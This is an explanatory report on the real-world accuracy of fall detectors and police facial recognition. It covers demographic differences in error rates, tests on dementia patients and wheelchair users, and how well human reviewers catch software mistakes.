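Developers usually train and test fall detectors on video of healthy volunteers falling onto mats. To find out how well such detectors handle real accidents, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (*OmniFall*, 2025) trained the same video network separately on several collections of staged falls. They tested each version on clips from its own collection that were not used in training, and on clips from 818 videos of real accidents. The table gives four of the results.

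| Training collection | Sensitivity, staged | Sensitivity, real | False positive rate, staged | False positive rate, real | F1, staged | F1, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le2i | 100% | 57% | 0% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| CMDFall | 91% | 51% | 0.7% | 13% | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| UP-Fall | 58% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| CaucaFall | 100% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.14 |

A detector with a perfect score on staged falls could therefore still miss nearly half of the real ones, and two detectors missed at least nine in ten. Training on eight staged collections together raised the F1 score on real falls to 0.61. The improvement probably came from the variety of rooms, people and camera positions rather than the amount of video, since CMDFall alone supplied nearly as many hours.

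The detectors were even worse at recognising someone lying on the floor after a fall. The version trained on CMDFall recognised this in 92% of staged cases but only 10% of real ones. Volunteers usually get up straight away, so staged collections contain few examples of people who can't. This failure matters more for an older person living alone, because a system that misses a one-second fall could still raise an alert if it recognised the person on the floor in the hours that follow. General vision-language models also tended to confuse people who had fallen with people who were simply lying down.

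Schneider and colleagues generated 12,000 five-second artificial video clips of people of all ages, including scenes of people remaining on the ground. Training on these clips made the network substantially better at recognising people who had fallen. The video generator had faults, such as making people smile as they fell, which the researchers corrected by asking for startled or panicked expressions.

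The accident videos don't closely resemble hospital ward footage either. Many show outdoor scenes or were filmed with moving cameras, and the researchers chose clips that showed the fall clearly. A fixed camera in a familiar room should be easier for the software, while a slow fall behind a bed may be harder. Part of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the change of setting rather than the difference between acted and real falls.

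The F1 scores for real accidents also don't show how much precision depends on how common falls are. The CMDFall version's figures imply that its precision was about 54% and that nearly a quarter of the test segments were falls, whereas almost none would be on a ward. The segments lasted 2.4 seconds on average, and a camera that analysed one after another with a false positive rate of 13% would raise more than 4,000 false alerts per patient per day. Developers can raise the detection threshold to prevent this, but the detector will then catch fewer than the 51% of real falls it caught in this test.

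Researchers have little choice but to stage falls. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) describes a test of low-resolution thermal video in which six performers fell in a laboratory and members of the research team fell at home. All were much younger than the people the system is for. Older people fall more slowly and in more varied ways, often at night, beside furniture or in bathrooms. The laboratory performers also got up within seconds, and the model classified several of their falls as deliberate.

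The home test included only nine visible falls. Even if a detector caught all nine, its true sensitivity could be as low as 66% at the usual 95% confidence level. Collecting 100 real falls on the 28-patient ward would take more than seven years. Fifty such wards could record that many in about eight weeks, so hospitals that want a reliable figure will probably have to pool their footage.

### The Metropolitan Police's alert records

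The Metropolitan Police's latest annual report on live facial recognition (LFR) covers September 2024 to September 2025. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) counts 203 deployments, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests in that period. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) reports ten false alerts among more than three million faces. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes.

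The force describes this as a false alert rate of 0.0003%. As a share of alerts, the rate is 0.5%, about 1,400 times as high but still very low, so precision was 99.5%. The 2026 log had 17 confirmed false alerts among about 2,900 alerts, a precision of 99.4%.

These results are far better than those in the worked example. The false alert rate in the 2026 log works out at about one per 270,000 faces, compared with one per 20,000 for Corsight at threshold 60. At the log's rate, a street with 24,000 passers-by a day would produce one false alert about every 11 days. Even if the system caught only four wanted people a day, about 98% of its alerts would be correct. The police and the laboratory used different software, thresholds and watchlists, so the comparison does not show which product is better. The low false alert rate could also be due to a strict threshold, which would make the system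 miss more wanted people.

The log has gaps. It includes about 50 alerts that officers judged true without confirming them, three times as many as were confirmed false. The categories don't add up to the total in at least four rows. For example, the row for Bromley on 29 September shows seven alerts, four of which led to arrests, but counts none as true or false. Even if every unconfirmed or uncategorised alert was false, about 97% of alerts would still have been correct.

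In 2020, 87.5% of the force's alerts were false, according to South West Londoner. By 2025 that share had fallen to 0.56%. Better software probably accounts for much of the improvement in precision, but the force can also raise it by choosing places where more wanted people pass. Nearly all of its 2026 deployments were at what it classes as crime hotspots.

By contrast, the British Transport Police's trial at London railway stations had produced only one alert by June 2026, after scanning more than 330,000 faces, and that alert was a false match, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Precision was therefore zero, though one alert is too few to estimate it reliably. The lack of correct alerts among so many faces means that either hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras or the software missed those who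 did.

### Wanted people who pass without an alert

Police logs aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because they record only people who triggered an alert. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after 61 correct alerts among 180,000 scanned faces. That figure is the precision, the share of alerts that were correct. A system that recognised only one wanted person in ten could have produced the same record.

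Arrest totals don't measure misses either. They rise when the police scan more people or add more names to the watchlist, even if the software gets no better at recognising faces. The number of faces seen isn't a reliable count of people, because someone who passes the camera five times may count as five faces and someone who hides their face may not be counted.

The 2026 log does not show how many times the software missed people on the watchlist, and rough estimates vary widely. The log contains about 2,860 alerts that were probably correct. If the software recognised 87% of the watchlisted people who passed, as Corsight did at threshold 60, it missed them about 440 times. If it recognised only half, it missed them about 2,860 times.

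## Unequal error rates between groups of people

Face recognition software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. NIST calls this difference a demographic differential, because "bias" has other meanings in statistics and engineering. Researchers usually compare groups by sex, age or ethnicity. They need to report false positives and misses separately, because the two errors harm different people.

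In live facial recognition, a false positive harms a passer-by, whom officers may stop. In a retrospective search, it puts at risk someone in the database who looks like the person in the probe image and may become a suspect. The person in the probe image is unknown and usually unaffected. A miss usually benefits a wanted person and harms the public, but if the police are looking for a missing child, it harms the child.

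A group can have more false positives but fewer misses than other groups when the software gives its members higher similarity scores in general, both for two pictures of one person and for pictures of two different people. A higher threshold for that group would reduce both differences, but most systems apply one threshold to everyone because they cannot adjust it to the person in the picture. If the software is worse at telling members of a group apart, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

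### NIST's results since 2019

In December 2019 NIST published a study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers (counts from Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*). Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different demographic groups. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and tended to be higher for women, for people from East Asia and Africa, and for the old and the very young. Miss rates differed much less.

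The industry objected that a large ratio between two very small rates may not matter. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* reports that only four of 116 algorithms tested on US mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. In one of NIST's examples, the rate for Black men was 0.025%, or one comparison in 4,000. This is a reasonable defence of software that unlocks phones, but searching a database raises the risk of a false match. By the formula given earlier, a search of 10,000 photographs of Black men at that rate would have about a 92% chance of returning a false match.

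NIST now publishes how error rates differ between groups for each algorithm it tests. For its table of one-to-many error rates, it searches a gallery of about 350,000 people for portraits of people from eight groups: men and women born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return somebody, is 0.2% for East European women. In NIST's examples, one algorithm's FPIR for every other group is at most three times that rate. Another algorithm's FPIR for East Asian women is about 40%, or about 200 times the rate for East European women.

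Part of that gap comes from the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 East European women. Calculating the rate per comparison allows for this and reduces the ratio from 200 to about 60. The gallery contains only 10,675 West African women, so the same adjustment raises their rate from 19 to about 50 times that of East European women. A police force therefore can't apply the published FPIRs to its own database, although it can use them to compare algorithms.

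Sex, age and region have a combined effect on error rates. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports how a 2023 algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics performed on pairs of strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth. The algorithm falsely matched about one pair in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. All the pictures were good frontal portraits, so poor photography doesn't explain the differences.

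Age also affects misses, because children's faces change quickly. In another of Grother's examples, an algorithm searched for people whose stored pictures had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. It missed 15.5% of the girls and 22.3% of the boys. Recognition was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60, though some algorithms did much better with teenagers than others. Old custody photographs of teenagers are therefore likely to produce more misses than equally old photographs of adults.

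NIST's one-to-many table covers only adults, and it uses country of birth as a substitute for ethnicity, which NIST's records don't include in enough detail. The results may not apply directly to Black or Asian people born in Britain.

### The software for the British custody database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software that British police were using to search the national custody database. The test used still photographs of the volunteers from the Corsight test and the same set of about 180,000 custody photographs. The photographs were of good quality, with about 200 pixels between the eyes.

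Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people in the database. Differences between groups appeared when the laboratory applied thresholds and added 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. The table gives the FPIR at two thresholds and the true positive identification rate (TPIR) at a stricter one.

| Group | FPIR at 0.7 | FPIR at 0.8 | TPIR at 0.9 |
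|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for White people overall, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The White figure appears to come from a single volunteer, so it can't support a ratio as precise as "137 times", but the difference is much too large to be chance. At 0.9 there were no false positives in any group, but the software found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black people.

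These results suggest two different problems. Asian people had more false positives than White people but fewer misses, as if their scores were generally higher. Black people had more of both errors, so a separate threshold would have helped them less. Raising the threshold for everyone from 0.8 to 0.9 removed the false positives but lowered the overall TPIR from 99% to 92%, with the largest drop among Black men.

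Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known of the problem since September 2024, when they learned of an earlier review by the laboratory. The review had found that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the differences. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

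The council's documents describe this as a serious loss of effectiveness, but the two percentages don't show how many useful leads the police lost. The 42-point drop includes both correct matches and false ones that the police were better off without. In the laboratory's test, even raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered TPIR by only seven points. Either many of the lost leads were false, or real probe images are so much worse than the test photographs that correct matches score far lower. The council could have found out by checking a sample of the lost matches against case outcomes.

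Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. The Home Office and the council refused to reveal the threshold in use. The Home Office said in its defence that trained officers review every result, and that it had bought a replacement with "no statistically significant bias".

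The replacement software comes from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors on the same photographs at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, and therefore no difference in error rates between groups. Within that range, the software found everyone who was in the database and returned no matches for people who weren't.

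The differences reappear outside that range, but they are much smaller than Cognitec's. At a threshold with an overall FPIR of 2%, Idemia's FPIR was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women. At a similar overall FPIR of 2.7%, Cognitec's rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. At a very strict threshold, Idemia found 90% of Black women and 96% of White men. The new software therefore makes fewer errors and distributes them more evenly.

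The range of thresholds that gave perfect results in the test may not do so in the full database, which has about 100 times as many photographs. In the test, each tenfold reduction in false positives required a threshold about 480 points higher. If that trend continues, the police would need a threshold of about 4,000, just above the top of the range, to get the same result from 19 million photographs. The software would still miss very few people at that threshold, since it found 99% of them at 6,040. Blurred or dark probe images are a bigger uncertainty, because they lower the scores of correct matches and the test included none.

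### What "equitable" means in the Corsight test

The National Physical Laboratory also judged whether Corsight's live facial recognition was "equitable". It counted a system as equitable if any statistically significant difference between groups was inconsequential for the people affected. One benchmark was the College of Policing's suggested limit of one false alert per 1,000 people. The FPIRs in the table are for the full watchlist of 180,000, but the verdicts are for a watchlist of 18,000.

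| Threshold | False alerts | Volunteers falsely matched | FPIR, Black | FPIR, White | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.12% | Not equitable |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0% | Not equitable |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0% | Equitable |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.18% | 0% | Equitable |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | Equitable |

The verdict changes between 50 and 55 because the number of false alerts becomes too small for a statistical test to detect a difference between groups. The laboratory itself says that the seven false alerts at 55 are too few to reveal one. All seven came from a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man, and there is no sign that the software begins to treat the groups equally at that point.

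By the usual convention, a difference between groups is statistically significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when the groups were really equal. A non-significant result means only that the test did not rule out equality. Suppose the true chance of a false match is 2% for each person in one group and 0.2% in another, a tenfold difference. With 100 volunteers in each group, the most likely result is about two people falsely matched in the first group and none in the second. Even five in the first and none in the second would not be significant, and the chance of six or more in the first is below 2%, so a test of this size would almost always fail to detect the difference.

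The same data are compatible with a rate that would fail the laboratory's benchmark. At threshold 55, the FPIR for Black women was 0.83%, and the standard error was just as large. A rate two standard errors above the estimate would be about 2.5%. For a watchlist of 18,000, that corresponds to about one false alert for every 400 Black women who pass. The true rate may also be far lower. The laboratory could have settled the matter by testing more volunteers or by publishing the range of differences that its data could not exclude.

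Watchlist size also affects whether the laboratory judges the system equitable. At threshold 45, the estimated FPIR for Black women is 0.50% with a watchlist of 18,000 and 0.05% with one of 1,800. The laboratory calls the system inequitable with the larger watchlist and equitable with the smaller one, although the ratio between the groups is the same. It makes sense to worry less about rarer errors, but "equitable" here means that false alerts are rare enough, and a reader could easily take it to mean that they are equally common across groups.

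### Black people found more often in Essex

TPIRs also differed in the Corsight test. At threshold 55, the software recognised Black men on 94% of their walks past the cameras and White men on 86%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the weather or camera positions may have contributed to it, because more Black volunteers came on the day when the software did best.

A second study found a difference in the same direction, which makes chance a less convincing explanation than it was for the first study alone. Researchers from Cambridge University tested the Corsight system as Essex Police had set it up, with volunteers on the watchlist. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the system correctly identified only about half of them. It was more likely to identify men than women, and significantly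 more likely to identify Black participants than people from other ethnic groups.

Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, concluded that an offender walking past the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black. If equally wanted people face different chances of being caught, the police are enforcing the law unequally, even though a correct alert does not wrong an innocent person and nobody has a right to escape an arrest warrant. Making the software recognise everyone else as well as it recognises Black men would remove the inequality without missing more offenders.

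False alerts were rare at the higher thresholds, but how unevenly they fell across groups is unknown. The National Physical Laboratory found a significant difference in false positives at thresholds of 50 and below. Above that, it had too few false alerts to tell whether there was a difference, and the Cambridge study had only six misidentified people. Essex Police (2026) therefore goes too far in stressing that neither study found the algorithm to "disproportionately or excessively" misidentify people.

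Big Brother Watch accused the force of taking the supplier's claims at face value and scanning 2.5 million faces with a system it had not tested. The force's equality assessment partly supports the accusation. According to Essex Police (2026), the supplier provided American test results from July 2022 during procurement. The assessment also lists the Cambridge study and an independent academic review, but both examined a system that the force had already deployed.

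### Who the police search for

Unequal software is not the only reason why false matches fall unequally. The expected number also depends on who is in the database and whose pictures the police submit. For each group, if false matches between groups are rare enough to ignore,

false matches = searches × chance of a false match per comparison × people of that group in the database

NIST gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in a gallery. The software falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million. A thousand searches for women who are not in the gallery then produce about 200 false matches, and a thousand such searches for men produce eight, even though the gallery contains four times as many men. But if the police search for 50 women and 1,950 men, they can expect about 10 false matches with women and 16 with men. Most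 of the people falsely matched are then men, although each search for a woman is still 25 times as likely to produce a false match.

The National Physical Laboratory did a similar calculation with its Cognitec results. It first assumed that the police searched for equal numbers of people from each of the six groups, then that the groups were searched for in the same proportions as among people arrested in England and Wales. The table gives the share of false top candidates from each group at threshold 0.7.

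| Group | Share of arrests | False candidates, equal searches | False candidates, searches matching arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

Changing the mix of people searched for reduced Black women's share of the candidate lists from 37% to 9% and raised White men's from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concludes that this mix can affect candidate lists more than the algorithm's bias does. That is correct for who ends up on the lists. But Black women appear nine times as often as expected from their share of searches, and White men less than half as often, and the algorithm matters more for that difference.

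The threshold also affects these shares. When the laboratory applied none and again assumed that searches followed arrests, White men made up 47% of the false top candidates and Black women 4%. The shares are more equal without a threshold only because every search then returns somebody, whereas at a threshold of 0.7 only 13% of the searches for absent people returned anyone.

The laboratory's database had equal numbers of people from each group, unlike a real one. If the police photograph people from one neighbourhood or ethnic group more often, more of them will be in the database. Each will then be at risk of a false match in every later search for someone who looks similar, even if the software is equally accurate for every group.

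### Causes and remedies

False positives and misses have partly different causes, and misses often result from how the photograph was taken. According to NIST, cameras may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height may film very tall or short people at an awkward angle. Better lighting and camera placement should reduce these misses without any change to the software.

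False positives occur mainly because two faces are similar, so good photographs do not prevent them. The leading explanation for the differences between groups is that a network trained on few faces from a group is worse at telling those faces apart. The best evidence is that some algorithms from Chinese developers have low false match rates for Chinese faces, as Grother reports, whereas many other algorithms have high ones. East Asian faces are therefore evidently not harder to distinguish in themselves. More varied training data may not be enough to remove the differences, because developers rarely train their networks to equalise false positive rates.

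Training data explains differences in error rates between age groups less fully. Apple warns that its face unlocking is more likely to mistake one child under 13 for another, because their features may not have fully developed. If so, some of the difficulty comes from the faces themselves, and training on more pictures of children might only partly reduce the errors.

A police force or shop can probably reduce the disparity most by choosing a better algorithm, as the change from Cognitec to Idemia suggests. It can also set the threshold by the group with the highest FPIR instead of by the average. NIST recommends this, along with testing the buyer's own system before use. A stricter threshold causes more misses for everyone. The increase was large for Cognitec, but Idemia's test results indicate that a strict threshold would add almost none.

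Some developers adjust each search score according to how the probe image compares with the rest of the database. This can keep false positives roughly constant between groups or as the database grows. The drawback is that a score then depends on who else is in the database, so adding or removing people can change a result.

Setting a different threshold for each ethnic group would be more direct, but the software would first have to classify every passer-by by ethnicity. It would misclassify some of them, and people of mixed ethnicity would have no obvious threshold. The British tests do not report results for such people separately. Only 24 of the 401 volunteers were in the "mixed and other" category, which is too few to measure rare errors.

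### Pain in people with dementia

Patients can differ from the people in the training pictures in ways that have nothing to do with ethnicity. Pain analysis is an important example, because the people who could benefit most are often those who can't say that they are in pain. The software usually locates landmarks on the face, estimates how strongly certain muscles are contracting, and adds up the results. On one widely used research scale,

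pain score = brow lowering + tightening around the eyes + nose wrinkling or lip raising + closed eyes

The first three terms run from 0 to 5 and the last is 0 or 1, so the maximum is 16.

The software can overestimate or underestimate pain in older people. If it reads a man's permanent frown lines as a brow lowering of 2, he scores 3 whenever he is asleep, even without pain, because closed eyes add 1. A woman with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face, may also score only 3 while in severe pain. Comparing each patient with their own resting face would help with the frown lines, but it can't detect expressions that the face no longer makes.

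In 2019 Azin Asgarian and colleagues in Toronto tested seven facial landmark detectors on older people with and without dementia. The detectors were less accurate for those with dementia, and retraining on other collections of faces did not remove the difference. The software measures muscle movements from the landmarks, so an error in them affects every later step.

The study measured landmarks, not missed pain, so it does not establish how many patients would go untreated. That number is difficult to measure because a patient with severe dementia may be unable to confirm whether they are in pain, so researchers have to compare the software with trained observers. If the observers underestimate pain in some patients, software trained on their ratings will too, and will appear accurate when compared with them. The best-known public collection of pain videos doesn't help much, since it shows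 25 adults with shoulder problems. Results for Black or Asian people with dementia are especially scarce, although the software's difficulties with dementia and with dark skin could well add up.

### Wheelchair users, children and frail patients

Fall detectors are also built on assumptions about bodies. Suppose a detector registers a fall only when the hips drop by at least 70 centimetres. A standing adult's hips are about 90 centimetres from the floor, so a fall can meet the condition. The hips of someone in a wheelchair are only about 50 centimetres up, so the detector cannot register that person sliding to the floor. It would also miss a fall by a child one metre tall.

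Developers could instead require a drop of 40% of the person's height. That works for the child, whose hips start at about half their height. It still fails for the wheelchair user, who would have to drop 68 centimetres if they are 1.7 metres tall. A separate rule for seated people could detect the fall, but it might also raise an alert whenever someone moves from the wheelchair to a low bed.

A pose estimation network looks for the same joints in everyone, so it may place a knee on an empty trouser leg or on part of a wheelchair. A confidence threshold can remove such points, but a rule that needs them will then have no input. A rule based on trunk angle could also report a fall when a severely stooped patient is walking safely, because the patient's trunk may be closer to horizontal than vertical.

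Trained classifiers do not rely on fixed rules, but the staged falls they learn from mostly show healthy adults. Staging falls by frail people or from wheelchairs would endanger the actors. Artificial video could fill the gap, but developers would still need real footage to check that the generated bodies move realistically.

The published tests described so far can't be used to compare these groups with other patients. None of the clearances for camera pulse products covers children under 12, so that gap is at least explicit. Fall detectors often come with no such limits, so a hospital has to ask the supplier which patients it tested them on.

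A detector's overall sensitivity could be high even if it failed completely for a small group. If 5 of 100 recorded falls were from wheelchairs and the detector missed only those five, its overall sensitivity would be 95%. Even if it caught all five, its true sensitivity for wheelchair users could be as low as 48%, at the 95% confidence level, because the sample is so small. Hospitals that pool their footage could also record each patient's age, mobility and use of a wheelchair.

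## What human checking corrects and what it misses

Police forces and suppliers often answer worries about errors by saying that a person checks every match. The Home Office made this defence when the Cognitec results became public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* quotes a commentator who says it is "stunningly easy" to write rules that largely remove the risk of discrimination, for instance by requiring extra confirmation of every match.

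A reviewer can reject an alert but can't find a wanted person whom the software missed. Checking therefore reduces false alerts but not misses, and it adds a miss whenever the reviewer rejects a correct alert. For example, if a reviewer rejects 70% of false alerts and, by mistake, 10% of correct ones, 30% of the false alerts and 90% of the correct ones remain.

| False alerts among 1,000 | False alerts rejected | Correct alerts rejected | Precision before | Precision after |
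|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 50% | 75% |
| 6 | 4 | 99 | 99.4% | 99.8% |

The second row has about the same share of false alerts as the Metropolitan Police's log. In that row, the reviewer spares four people a wrongful stop but lets 99 wanted people go. Officers can avoid letting them go by stopping people when a match is doubtful and asking their names, but then the review no longer prevents wrongful stops.

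### How well people match unfamiliar faces

Most people can recognise a friend in a bad photograph, but the average person makes errors on 20% to 30% of comparisons between strangers' faces (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, 2023). Doing the task for a living doesn't seem to help much. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards, and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. On a standard test they did no better than the general public, and officers with long service did no better than new ones.

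The results of a database search are harder for reviewers to check, because the software has picked faces that resemble the person being searched for. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues used a Cognitec product to find the eight faces most like each passport applicant among more than a million passport photographs. In half the lists, they replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there. Towler and colleagues later gave the same test to seven super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces.

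| Group | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Super-recognisers | 7 | 76% |

The passport officers checked about 60 lists a day in their jobs and were still wrong more than half the time. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so hiring applicants who do well on a test would probably improve accuracy more than years of practice. The gap between examiners and super-recognisers is unreliable because each group had only seven people.

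In an older experiment, in which people had chosen the ten faces, participants made errors only about 30% of the time. Those photographs were taken minutes apart, whereas the passport photographs were taken years apart, which makes the same person harder to recognise. But errors were just as common when the applicant wasn't in the list, which ageing can't explain. The likelier cause is that a search of a million faces turns up very close look-alikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites findings by other researchers that more accurate software makes the reviewer's job harder still, and that examiners make more false choices and find fewer targets as the list grows from 10 to 100 faces.

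Experts do much better when they have time. Towler and colleagues entered several groups in an international test for forensic scientists that used 20 difficult pairs of faces. The score is the chance of rating a pair showing the same person as more alike than a pair showing two different people, so guessing scores 50%. Examiners scored 91.0%, super-recognisers 88.0%, face recognition networks 87.6% and novices 76.2%. Forensic laboratories, where about three people on average contributed to each answer, scored 97.4%.

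The examiners spent an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, while the super-recognisers spent 1.1 hours. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident judgements that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no such errors. Super-recognisers may therefore be suited to working in a police van, where decisions have to be quick and officers can correct a mistake by talking to the person, but a court shouldn't take their confidence as a sign that they are right.

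The Federation of American Scientists warns that people match faces of their own race better than others, so reviewers may repeat the software's uneven errors. White and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their passport experiment, where participants judged 52.3% of non-Caucasian faces correctly and 48.1% of Caucasian ones. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software probably had closer look-alikes to choose from for Caucasian faces. The make-up of a database can affect the reviewers' errors as well as the software's.

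### False matches at strict thresholds

A higher threshold lets through fewer false matches, but the people in those that remain look more alike, at least to the software. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested whether people can still catch these errors. They made about nine million comparisons in total, using four commercial algorithms, and took false matches from three ranges of each algorithm's scores. At thresholds in the lowest range, an algorithm mistakes between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers for the same person, while in the highest range it does so for between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

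Each of 801 untrained people judged nine false matches and three true ones from one of four algorithms, without knowing what the algorithm had decided. They caught some of the false matches, but fewer at the stricter thresholds. Their success also depended on the algorithm, although all four were about equally accurate. The researchers used the highest-scoring false matches in each range, so reviewers would probably do somewhat better with typical ones.

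A buyer therefore can't assume that reviewers will catch a fixed share of the software's errors. Suppose a loose threshold lets through 100 false matches and reviewers catch 60, leaving 40. A stricter threshold might let through only ten, of which reviewers catch three, leaving seven. That is still far better than 40, but it is more than the four that would remain if reviewers caught 60% again.

People catch a machine's errors most easily when the machine confuses faces that look different to them. In Towler and colleagues' test, the networks tended to rate two strangers as more alike when people rated them as less alike. This is encouraging, but the test had only seven pairs of strangers. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which people and an algorithm tended to have trouble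 with the same pairs. A police force would have to test its own reviewers on its own software's mistakes to know which result applies.

### When reviewers see the software's answer

People who review alerts usually know that the software has already reported a match. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested how seeing a system's answer affected the decisions of 129 people. Participants saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each and decided whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%.

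Participants changed a wrong answer to a right one 1,513 times after the system gave a correct verdict. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, they gave up a right answer in 138 of 774 cases. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Participants gave up a right answer in a third of the cases where they had guessed, but in 7% of those where they had felt certain.

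The participants scored below the 92.3% they would have reached by accepting every verdict, so they must have overruled many correct verdicts as well as accepting wrong ones. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, report the same pattern. In one set of data, 101 people improved from 75.8% to 85.0% with a system that was right 97.6% of the time. In a new experiment with 160 people and a 95% accurate system, the average score was again below the system's accuracy, but a few people scored 100% by following the system when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong.

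People who trusted the system more gained more from it, as one would expect with an accurate system. The same trust could do harm when probe images are blurred, because the software's first candidate is then often wrong.

In these experiments, half the pairs showed two different people. Mueller and colleagues made such pairs rare, 16 out of 160, and used a real system that made no errors on them. One group saw the system's similarity scores and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount in telling faces apart, but the group that saw only the verdict became more willing to answer "match" and so accepted more pairs that showed different people. The scores allowed people to notice when the system had been close to its threshold. Nobody in either group was as accurate as the system.

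People miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed about a quarter of mismatched pairs when such pairs made up half the test, and nearly half when they made up a tenth. In the Metropolitan Police's log, fewer than one alert in 100 was false, so an officer may see hundreds of correct alerts before a false one and has good reason to expect the next alert to be correct.

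Retrospective searches produce lists instead of single alerts. The Italian police system always returns 50 candidates, each with a similarity percentage, from a database of more than ten million photographs. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, had 180 untrained people use a copy of this system. When the person they were looking for wasn't in the list, participants still picked someone in 28% of answers if the screen showed several faces in a grid, and in about 40% if it showed faces one at a time or in a column of four. The test used only 500 faces, some of them artificial, so real lists probably contain closer look-alikes.

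Showing the percentages had no significant effect overall, and telling people to ignore them didn't improve accuracy. When faces were shown one at a time, the rate of false choices was 24% among people who saw no percentages and 52% among those who saw them but were told to ignore them. Each of these groups had only 20 people, and the pattern was not statistically significant. Even so, hiding the percentages seems better than telling people to ignore them.

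### Why a witness may repeat the software's mistake

Police sometimes try to confirm a match by showing the candidate's photograph to a witness in a line-up, among photographs of people known to be innocent, called fillers. This check isn't fully independent of the software's search. The software chose the candidate because he resembles the person in the probe image, and the witness compares him with a memory of the same person. If he is an innocent look-alike, the resemblance that misled the software can also mislead the witness.

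An invented example shows roughly how much evidence is lost. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police suspect an innocent man because of his car, the witness might pick him only 10% of the time, so being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If police suspect him because software matched his face, the witness might pick him 40% of the time, so being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If the odds were even beforehand, being picked raises the probability of guilt to 86% in the first case and 60% in the second.

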